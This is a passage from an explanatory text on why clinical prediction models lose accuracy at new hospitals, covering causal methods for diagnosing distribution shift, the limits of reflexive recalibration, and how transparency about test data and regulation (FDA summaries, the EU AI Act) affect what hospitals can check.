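Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care, using eICU data. They trained the model at hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it in the South. Earlier work had found only small losses between regions, so they created a known difference by making patients under 63 five times as likely to enter the training sample. The Brier score rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the loss shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on both regions' data or on the South's alone, because they had limited themselves to 250 southern patients.

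The method therefore detected the age difference that the researchers had created. But nobody knows how much of the loss age caused, or whether the method divided the other 70% correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated faces, where they knew what had changed. They altered between one and six of nine mechanisms, such as how often men wear lipstick, and checked whether the method assigned the largest shares of a model's change in accuracy to the altered ones. It identified about 90% of them overall, but only 72% when two had changed. The score for six (91%) is less impressive than it looks, because choosing six of the nine at random would identify two thirds of them on average.

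For models that detect tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in P(X), how the slides look, and little to changes in P(Y | X), how likely a slide with a given appearance is to contain a tumour. There was no known answer to check this against, but it fits earlier findings that adapting models to unlabelled slides from a new hospital improves their performance.

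*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis. The scans came from four centres, and seven specialists had outlined the lesions. The researchers measured the overlap between a model's outline and a specialist's with the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. In one experiment, they trained models on one specialist's outlines and tested them on another's. In the other, they trained models on scans from three centres and tested them on scans from the fourth.

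| What the researchers changed | Loss attributed to outlining | Loss attributed to scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In both experiments, the larger average share went to the step the researchers had deliberately changed, but every spread in the table is larger than its average, so the method could easily identify the wrong step in a single comparison. A second measure, the F1 score, separated the steps less clearly. When only the specialist was meant to change, the method attributed 12.8% to outlining and 5.8% to scanning. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have outlined different sets of cases or changed their habits over time. Estimation error could have the same effect, and the researchers say the method still needs testing on artificial data with known causes.

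### Testing each mechanism for a difference

A simpler approach is to test whether each mechanism differs, without estimating its share of the performance loss. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to find out why models that worked about equally well for different groups of patients stopped doing so elsewhere.

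For each variable U in the causal graph, they tested whether

P(U | direct causes, old site) = P(U | direct causes, new site).

They weighted the records so that the direct causes of U had the same distribution at both sites, then compared the average of U between the sites. For example, the new site might have more skin cancer because its patients are older. Weighting by age removes that effect, so any remaining difference must have another source.

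The researchers' first model recognised skin conditions from photographs. It was trained on 12,024 cases from the United States, and they tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. They counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States and 12.86 in Colombia.

The tests found differences at every step. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency. Photographs differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex. One reason may be that the number of pictures per case differed. For women over 65 with one common benign growth, the median was three pictures in the American data and five in the Colombian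 data, though the Colombian figure came from only 18 cases.

The second model used health records to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units at one Boston hospital and tested it on that hospital's cardiac units. Patients in the two types of unit differed in age, sex, treatments and five existing illnesses. After accounting for those differences, the researchers found no significant difference in laboratory results and vital signs, or in the frequency of long stays.

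They call such combinations compound shifts, and conclude that realistic shifts are often too complex for existing repairs. In the intensive-care case, they point to the reason for admission, an unrecorded variable that influences nearly everything else.

The researchers adjusted the second model's predictions to treat age groups more equally in the general units, without accounting for this. The accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 percentage points to 0.8 in those units, but rose from about 7 to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

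A negative result from these tests is only weak evidence that a mechanism is stable. Small samples can hide real differences, and because the tests compare averages, they could miss a measurement whose spread has widened but whose average is the same. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the tests to find possible problems, not to certify that a mechanism is stable.

### When the graph is wrong or the data are thin

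Both approaches depend on the causal graph, and a wrong arrow can change the diagnosis. In the earlier example of label shift, a test works equally well at two hospitals, but the disease is three times as common at B as at A. A model that is perfectly calibrated at A has a Brier score of 0.062 there and 0.140 at B. If the arrow is drawn correctly, from disease to test result, the method attributes the whole increase to the change in disease frequency. If the arrow is reversed, it attributes 37% to P(X), the distribution of test results, and 63% to P(Y | X), the probability of disease given a test result. Staff might then look for a change in the biology or the care, when the only difference is that the disease is more common at B.

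For the tissue slides, Zhang and colleagues drew the arrow from image to label because pathologists had labelled the images by looking at them. The shares might have been different with the arrow reversed. For the intensive-care model, Zhang and colleagues relied partly on a graph that Singh and colleagues had inferred from the same database.

Budhathoki and colleagues' method also requires every variable in the graph to be recorded, the mechanisms to change independently, and the graph itself to stay the same. The unrecorded reason for admission in the Boston data would violate the first two requirements.

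Reweighting can't represent kinds of patients that the old hospital never saw, and kinds it rarely saw are almost as much of a problem. Suppose the old hospital ordered a lactate test for 10 of 1,000 patients and the new one orders it for 60%. Each of those 10 patients gets a weight of 60, and together they determine 60% of the estimated score.

This can take a surprising amount of data. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with one input and two mechanisms, the true contribution of P(Y | X) was 0.169. The typical (root mean square) error of their estimate was about 0.12 with 10,000 records and about 0.04 with 50,000. Their intensive-care example had more variables and only 250 patients from the South, so its 29.5% is best read as a rough estimate.

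Since the true graph is usually unknown, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) treats each proposed cause as a hypothesis. It first tests whether performance has dropped a lot in any subgroup, then whether a change involving a few chosen variables explains the drop in all subgroups. This can reject a bad explanation without assuming any candidate is right. Someone still has to propose the candidates, because the number of possible combinations of variables grows exponentially with the number of variables.

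### Why the cause matters for the repair

Many researchers skip the diagnosis when a model's predicted risks are too high or too low, and recalibrate it. A common formula is

log-odds(new risk) = a + b · log-odds(old risk),

with a and b chosen to fit local outcomes. The simplest version sets b = 1, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that investigators should look for the cause first. An invented example shows why. A model gives non-smokers a 5% risk of a heart attack and smokers a 20% risk. At a new hospital, it gives every patient 5%, but 9.5% have a heart attack. Recalibration with b = 1 would change every prediction to 9.5%. At least three different situations could produce these figures:

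| Cause | Result of recalibrating | Better repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error: 30% of patients smoke, but the data list everyone as a non-smoker | Too low for smokers (20%) and too high for the rest (5%) | Correct the smoking data |
| Different care: nobody smokes, but doctors rarely prescribe a preventive drug that the original patients took | Correct until doctors start prescribing it | Recalibrate, and check again when care changes |
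| Different patients: nobody smokes, but half have an unrecorded illness that raises their risk to 14% | Too low for those with the illness and too high for the rest (5%) | Record the illness and add it to the model |

If someone corrects the coding error in the smoking data after the model has been recalibrated, but forgets to undo the recalibration, the model will give smokers a risk of 33% instead of 20%.

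Swaminathan and colleagues give an example of a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. The model is miscalibrated at hospital B because pathologists there assess tumours differently from those at hospital A, where it was developed. If B's approach is unusual, a version recalibrated at B will do worse than the original in most other places. If B is about to adopt A's approach, the original will soon do better even at B.

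In some published cases, researchers have looked for the cause of a change in performance. In one, family history was a stronger predictor of prostate cancer in clinical records than in research studies. Research staff recorded any affected relative, while clinicians tended to note only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative at a young age. This explanation can help any hospital that knows how its own staff record family history. In another case, two dementia models still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after recalibration with b = 1. The researchers traced this to the patients' ages, because the links between dementia and predictors such as cholesterol vary with age.

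Most of these explanations are plausible but unproven. For example, one model of heart and metabolic disease overestimated risk in an Australian study. Swaminathan and colleagues list this example under both increased use of statins and blood-pressure drugs and a different definition of cardiovascular disease. The two causes need different fixes, and we can't tell from the overestimate alone how much each contributed.

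Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibrating a model once someone has considered why its calibration is poor. They cite Van Calster and colleagues among those who recommend updating a poorly calibrated model, but the two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Van Calster and colleagues' guidance also lists causes of poor calibration, including measurement error, different patients and different treatment policies.

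A full investigation takes expertise and good data, and patients may receive wrong predictions in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of a patient who has a 40% risk of a heart attack, is told it is 2%, and forgoes preventive treatment. If a hospital can't pause the model, temporarily recalibrating it seems better than leaving the error in place, provided that staff have checked the data feed first and keep looking for the cause.

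When the cause is clear, a repair can be limited to the step it affects. De Fauw and colleagues built a model that recommended referrals from three-dimensional scans of the retina. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another. The model first identified the layers of tissue in the scan, then used them to recommend a referral. The researchers retrained only the first step, using images from the new scanner, and the error rate on that scanner fell to 3%. They could do this because they knew that the scanner had changed and could label the tissue layers in its images.

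## What openness about test data can reveal

The researchers who repaired the retina model knew which scanner had produced each image, but a hospital that buys a model usually knows much less about the data behind the model's published score. The hospital would know more with test-data transparency, in which the developer discloses where the test data came from, how staff produced them and how the model scored on each part, and may also give access to the records.

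The argument for disclosure is short:

1. A score is direct evidence only about the causal regimes represented in the test data.
2. Outsiders can't tell which regimes those are unless somebody tells them.
3. So outsiders need disclosure to see where the evidence for a performance claim ends.

Premise 1 includes the word "direct" because causal reasoning can extend a result to another setting. A hospital in Lisbon can learn something from a test in Boston if it has reason to believe the mechanisms that affect the score work the same way in both cities. But it can't compare the mechanisms without knowing how the Boston hospitals admitted, measured and diagnosed their patients, so this reasoning also depends on disclosure.

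A test set also needs enough patients from a regime to represent it. Giustini and colleagues built their self-harm model on records from 15 countries, but three of those countries supplied fewer than ten training records each. Since 60% of the records went into training and 20% into the test set, each of the three would have supplied about three test records at most. A count of records by country shows that the test contains almost no evidence about these three, which a list of the 15 countries would not reveal.

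Very different collections of hospitals can produce the same score. An AUC of 0.85 could come from one hospital or twenty, and from patients of any age. A score reported without details of the test data may be accurate for a particular hospital, but nobody there can tell whether it is.

### A pooled score that hides two failures

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 patients from each of two countries. Staff recorded the outcome in 40% of patients in country A and 5% in country B. The model detects only each patient's country, so it gives everyone in A the same high score and everyone in B the same low one.

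As in the example of Sweden and Romania, this raises the pooled AUC. Patients from A make up 400 of the 450 with the outcome and 600 of the 1,550 without it, so the pooled AUC is

½ + ½(400/450 − 600/1,550) = 0.75.

For comparison, the table includes a blood test that detects 70% of cases in both countries and is correctly negative in 80% of the other patients.

| | Country A | Country B | Pooled |
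|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients with the recorded outcome | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| AUC of the model that recognises only the country | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUC of the blood test | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The model would not help a doctor in either country decide which patient to see first, but the pooled score makes it look as good as the blood test.

Other breakdowns might not reveal the problem. If the two countries have the same share of women and recording doesn't depend on sex, the model's AUC is 0.75 for both women and men. Checking calibration by country wouldn't reveal it either if the model predicts 40% for everyone in A and 5% for everyone in B, because those are the recorded rates.

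A reader who knows only the number of patients and the recorded rate in each country can calculate that a model could reach an AUC of 0.75 just by recognising the country. A pooled AUC of 0.76 would therefore not prove that the model had learned anything about patients.

Real differences can be as large as the invented one. In the self-harm data, the share of records that noted an earlier episode ranged from 3.0% in Sweden to 41.5% in Spain. Giustini and colleagues used the combined data to choose an alert threshold, which gave a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 62.8%. If both figures held in every country, about 26% of alerts would be correct at the overall rate of 13.7%, but only 6% at Sweden's rate and 61% at Spain's. The researchers accept that countries with such different rates would need different thresholds.

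### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can disclose more or less, and each addition lets outsiders check something new.

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, dates and labelling | Whether the test covered hospitals, years and a definition of the outcome like their own | How the model did at each site |
| Results and case mix by site | How much the score varies, and whether differences between sites inflate the pooled figure | Errors in the data or the calculations, and the effect of another definition |
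| Supervised access for an independent tester | Whether the published figures are correct, and how they change under other definitions | Anything the tester doesn't examine or report |
| The records, with the model or its scores | Any question that the records can answer | Patients and practices missing from the records |

Even a brief description of test data can help a hospital judge whether the results apply to its patients. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, a 2026 study of 20 products approved in Japan, describes the test data for a program that looks for nodules on lung scans. The 232 cases came from five American institutions and two public databases, so a Japanese hospital can see that the test offers no direct evidence about patients in Japan. The program's sensitivity was between 65% and 69% for each of four makes of scanner, which is reassuring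 about differences in equipment, but the results don't include a figure for each site.

A hospital can also use results by site to calculate the prediction interval described earlier, which estimates the range of scores to expect at a new site. It can give more attention to the test sites whose patients and practices resemble its own.

An independent tester can, for example, score the model under a stricter definition of sepsis or look for test records that nearly duplicate training records. In *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the share of near-duplicates at a range of similarity thresholds, because a developer could otherwise choose the most flattering one.

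Many of the comparisons between hospitals described earlier were possible only because approved researchers can use MIMIC and eICU. To check a performance claim, outsiders also need the model, or at least its score for each patient. A file listing each patient's site, outcome and score would be enough to recalculate the AUC at every site, and would reveal far less about patients than their full records.

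Imanov and colleagues propose a package that a developer can publish when the records have to stay private. It contains summary statistics, a log of each processing step, and a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with access to the data can therefore confirm that the developer tested the model on the dataset it described. They demonstrated the package on synthetic clinical notes, so it still needs to be tested on real ones.

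Disclosure can be selective at any level of detail. A developer could test a model at twelve hospitals, publish only the four best results, and be completely open about those four. If the developer had registered the list of hospitals before the test, readers could see that eight results were missing.

### FactSheets and Healthsheet

Suppliers in other industries already published declarations of how they tested their products when *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar declaration for AI services. The declaration would report performance separately for relevant groups, such as age groups and geographical areas. It would also list the scenarios the supplier had tested and explain how the service might respond to untested ones.

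Arnold and colleagues at IBM Research wanted these declarations to be voluntary at first. But they argued that suppliers shouldn't choose the metrics and test conditions, because suppliers could pick ones that made their service look good. If standards defined each metric precisely enough, customers could reproduce the results, and compulsory testing by a third party might be unnecessary. That works only for customers who have suitable data, which many hospitals lack.

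In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted an existing questionnaire for describing datasets to the needs of health care. They interviewed 21 experts and tried the new questionnaire on three public datasets. The experts complained most often about unclear descriptions of the data, subjective labels, and rules about whom to include. One interviewee pointed out that a heart attack could be defined by a blood test or by symptoms. Another concern was referral, because a collection of X-rays from a particular neonatal unit means very little to people who don't know which babies that hospital receives.

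Filling in such a questionnaire can also help the people who made the dataset. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite researchers who found several thousand duplicates when they documented BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train language models. But few dataset makers had filled one in. The paper that introduced the original questionnaire had 574 citations at the time, yet only a handful of the authors who cited it had completed one. Interviewees said the work earned people little credit.

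### What developers tell the public

Most of the evidence on current practice comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each medical device it authorises. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. They looked for basic facts that a reader would need before asking about causal regimes:

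| Information | Devices whose summary lacked it |
|---|---|
| Number of test sites | 81.6% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Demographics of the patients | 95.5% |
| Test or validation data available online | 88.6% |

Among the summaries that gave the number of sites, the median was four. Among those that gave the sample size, the median was 300 patients. Four sites give only a rough idea of how much a model's score varies between sites, and if 300 patients were divided among them, each site's score would be very imprecise.

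Developers put test or validation data online for 28.4% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones. The share assessed for demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%. The share with a peer-reviewed publication fell from 43.7% to 31.9%, though newer devices have had less time to accumulate publications.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, extended the period to August 2024 and covered 903 devices. They found a reported clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices. Of those studies, 28.7% had separate information on men and women, and 23.2% had information by age group. An AUC was available for only 16.2%.

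*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. The percentage used to be lower. An earlier review, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), covered 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023, and *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites 3.6% for regulatory documents. The reviews differ in what they counted, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

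All these figures cover only public information. The FDA may have received more information than it published, and a developer may have tested at several sites even if no number is reported. But a hospital choosing a model can't use information that wasn't published.

Other countries don't appear to do much better. None of the 20 radiology products in the Japanese study had complete information on the nationality or ethnicity, sex and age of its test patients, and 16 of them reported only how many patients there were. According to Windecker and colleagues, Europe has no dedicated public list of AI medical devices that have the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (2024) identified 26 products on the European and British markets that analyse images of stained tissue. Fewer than half had a peer-reviewed publication on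 their clinical validation.

Hospitals don't always test models themselves. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals didn't assess accuracy, and another in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed it. Hospitals that run no local test may have only the developer's documents to rely on.

### What guidelines and laws require

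Two voluntary guidelines, both published in 2024, cover much of what a reader needs to know. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. STANDING Together is a set of international recommendations on documenting and using health datasets so that developers can detect bias. The law requires less detail to be made public, and its most relevant European provisions don't apply yet.

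| Document | What it covers on test data | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Data sources, dates, centres, eligibility, treatments and outcome definition; differences in performance between groups and between hospitals or countries | Voluntary, though journals can require it |
| STANDING Together | How and why people collected the data, who is included or missing, and known limitations | Voluntary |
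| FDA draft guidance | Origin of the test data and results for subgroups, as part of a manufacturer's application | Non-binding draft |
| EU AI Act | Test data that represent the intended patients and setting; a description of the data in the technical documentation | Binding, but for medical devices only from 2 August 2028 |

TRIPOD+AI comes closest to the second level of disclosure, since its checklist includes variation between hospitals or countries. But it applies to research articles, and a company can sell a model without publishing one.

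The American document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). In July 2026 it was still a draft marked "Not for implementation". The FDA has placed the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it plans to publish if resources allow. Even final FDA guidance is normally a recommendation that manufacturers can depart from.

Under the EU's AI Act, test data for a high-risk system must reflect the geographical and practical setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. This is close to a legal version of Premise 1. Most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale count as high-risk. A notified body, a private organisation that checks whether products meet EU requirements, carries out the assessment. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (2026) explains that the notified body receives a description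 of the test data and can examine the data themselves where this is relevant and necessary.

Hospitals will receive less. According to *Guiding AI in radiology* (2025), developers must supply instructions that include performance characteristics and known limitations. The Act also mentions performance for specific groups of people, where appropriate, but does not expressly require a score for each test site. A notified body could therefore have the third level of disclosure, while the hospital has only part of the first two and the public has nothing.

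The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the high-risk uses the Act lists separately, including emergency triage systems, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

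A developer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The duties themselves could also change. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the AI Act's requirements developers needn't meet because existing product law already gives equivalent protection. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical-device law the main framework for these products.

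AI devices remain regulated during the delay because device law already applies. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, found that existing rules required robustness and transparency but often didn't make clear how much, and that the rigour of assessments varied between auditors. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (2026) reports a proposal for device law to specify what users must be told about validation data, and another to publish more through Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices.

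### Privacy, trade secrets and tuning to the test

Patient privacy is a good reason to restrict access to records, but a weak one for withholding the number of hospitals or the AUC at each. Tables can still identify people if they are too detailed. If a table shows that one patient at a small hospital had a rare infection and died, neighbours may know who it was. Statistical offices merge or blank out cells with small counts to prevent this, and developers can do the same. Readers can still tell from a blank cell that the test included few such patients.

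Privacy law can make independent checks harder. The 2026 regulation allows developers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. No one else may access data processed on this legal basis, and the developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A developer could publish an AUC for each ethnic group, but an outside tester couldn't use the same data to check it. Testers would need another legal basis or their own data.

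Companies may also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. This objection has some force for the records, which are expensive to collect and label and which a competitor could use to train its own model. It is much weaker for a description of the test. It wouldn't help anyone copy a sepsis model to know that its test patients came from two university hospitals and three rural ones, or how those hospitals defined sepsis. If a partnership is confidential, a developer can describe a hospital without naming it. One covid-19 product in the Japanese study had test cases from "Institution A and B" in Japan, with no description of what kind of institutions they were, which is a bigger problem than the missing names.

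Arnold and colleagues point to the stock market, where companies that want to sell shares must disclose extensive information about their finances and risks. This example shows that markets can function with compulsory disclosure, but it doesn't settle how much a medical company should reveal, because a prospectus doesn't contain patients' records.

Tuning is a more serious worry. If developers can score their models on a published test set as often as they like, they can keep the version that does best on those particular patients. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions, all with a true AUC of 0.80, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the 50 will score about 0.845 on average. In practice the versions would make similar errors on the same patients, so the best score would still be inflated, but by less.

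Keeping the test set secret from the public doesn't prevent this if the developer holds it, because the developer can run the same 50 trials in private. Having an independent body hold the records and limit the number of attempts helps. The body can publish a description of the test set and the results by site without releasing the records. It also needs to replace the data from time to time, since developers who know which hospitals are in the test could collect training data there. Their models would then do better at those hospitals but not necessarily elsewhere.

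### Demographics without care practices

A document can list the age, sex and ethnicity of every test patient but omit the information a hospital most needs, such as the test site's prescribing habits. The two dementia clinics described earlier would have had identical demographic tables, but a model based on prescriptions failed at the second because the clinics had opposite prescribing habits.

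The reviews of FDA summaries share this weakness. They count whether a summary includes demographics, sample size and similar facts, partly because these are easy to check. A developer could report all of them and still reveal nothing about how patients came to be tested or treated. The reviews therefore measure only minimal disclosure, and the gap in useful information is probably larger than their percentages suggest.

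A more useful document would describe the mechanisms that affect the inputs and the outcome. For the models discussed earlier, a few extra numbers from each site would have been enough to raise questions:

- For the appendicitis models, the share of children who had surgery, because the diagnosis was defined differently for them.
- For the self-harm model, the share of entries marked "unknown", because the researchers counted these as negative.
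- For a sepsis model, the share of patients with a lactate test and the rules for ordering one.
- For the dementia model, how often doctors prescribed the drug at each stage of the disease.

Missing values need a similar explanation. Imanov and colleagues recommend separating fields that don't exist at a site from fields that staff left empty. If a hospital's form has no box for smoking, the missing values reflect the form. If nurses complete the box only when they suspect lung disease, an empty box is a clue about the patient. The percentage of missing values alone would not distinguish these cases.

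No document can list every practice that might matter, because staff may not notice their own habits and some habits become important only for a particular model. Supervised access is valuable because it lets a tester investigate a suspicion that didn't occur to whoever wrote the description. Starting from the model's inputs can also keep the list manageable. For example, a model that doesn't use lactate values directly isn't affected by how many of them are missing.

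### Tests that nobody has run

Disclosure can't supply evidence about a regime that is missing from the test data. Suppose a share π of a new hospital's patients are of a kind that no test site had. The model's error rate at the hospital is

(1 − π) · (error for familiar patients) + π · (error for unfamiliar patients).

If 30% of the patients at a new site are unlike those in the test data, and the model is wrong for 6% of the others, its overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.2% to 34.2%. This range assumes that the 6% error rate still holds at the new site, which it may not if local practice differs. A longer description of the test sites doesn't narrow the range. To narrow it, someone has to test the model on the unfamiliar patients or give a medical reason to expect it to work for them.

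Open datasets have the same gap. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 collections of magnetic resonance scans, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country. Researchers anywhere can examine these open collections in detail, but they can't use them to test how a model would perform on scans from Malawi.

The missing test is often a clinical one. HealthDay reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, in a study in *PLOS Digital Health*, searched for trials of 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States up to December 2025. They could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and found three studies in total that had measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search may have missed some trials, but better summaries wouldn't provide trial results for devices that were never tested in a trial.

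Windecker and colleagues found 218 devices whose developers stated that they had not carried out a clinical performance study. A hospital that reads such a statement knows it can't rely on earlier clinical results, and can ask for a test before it buys the device.
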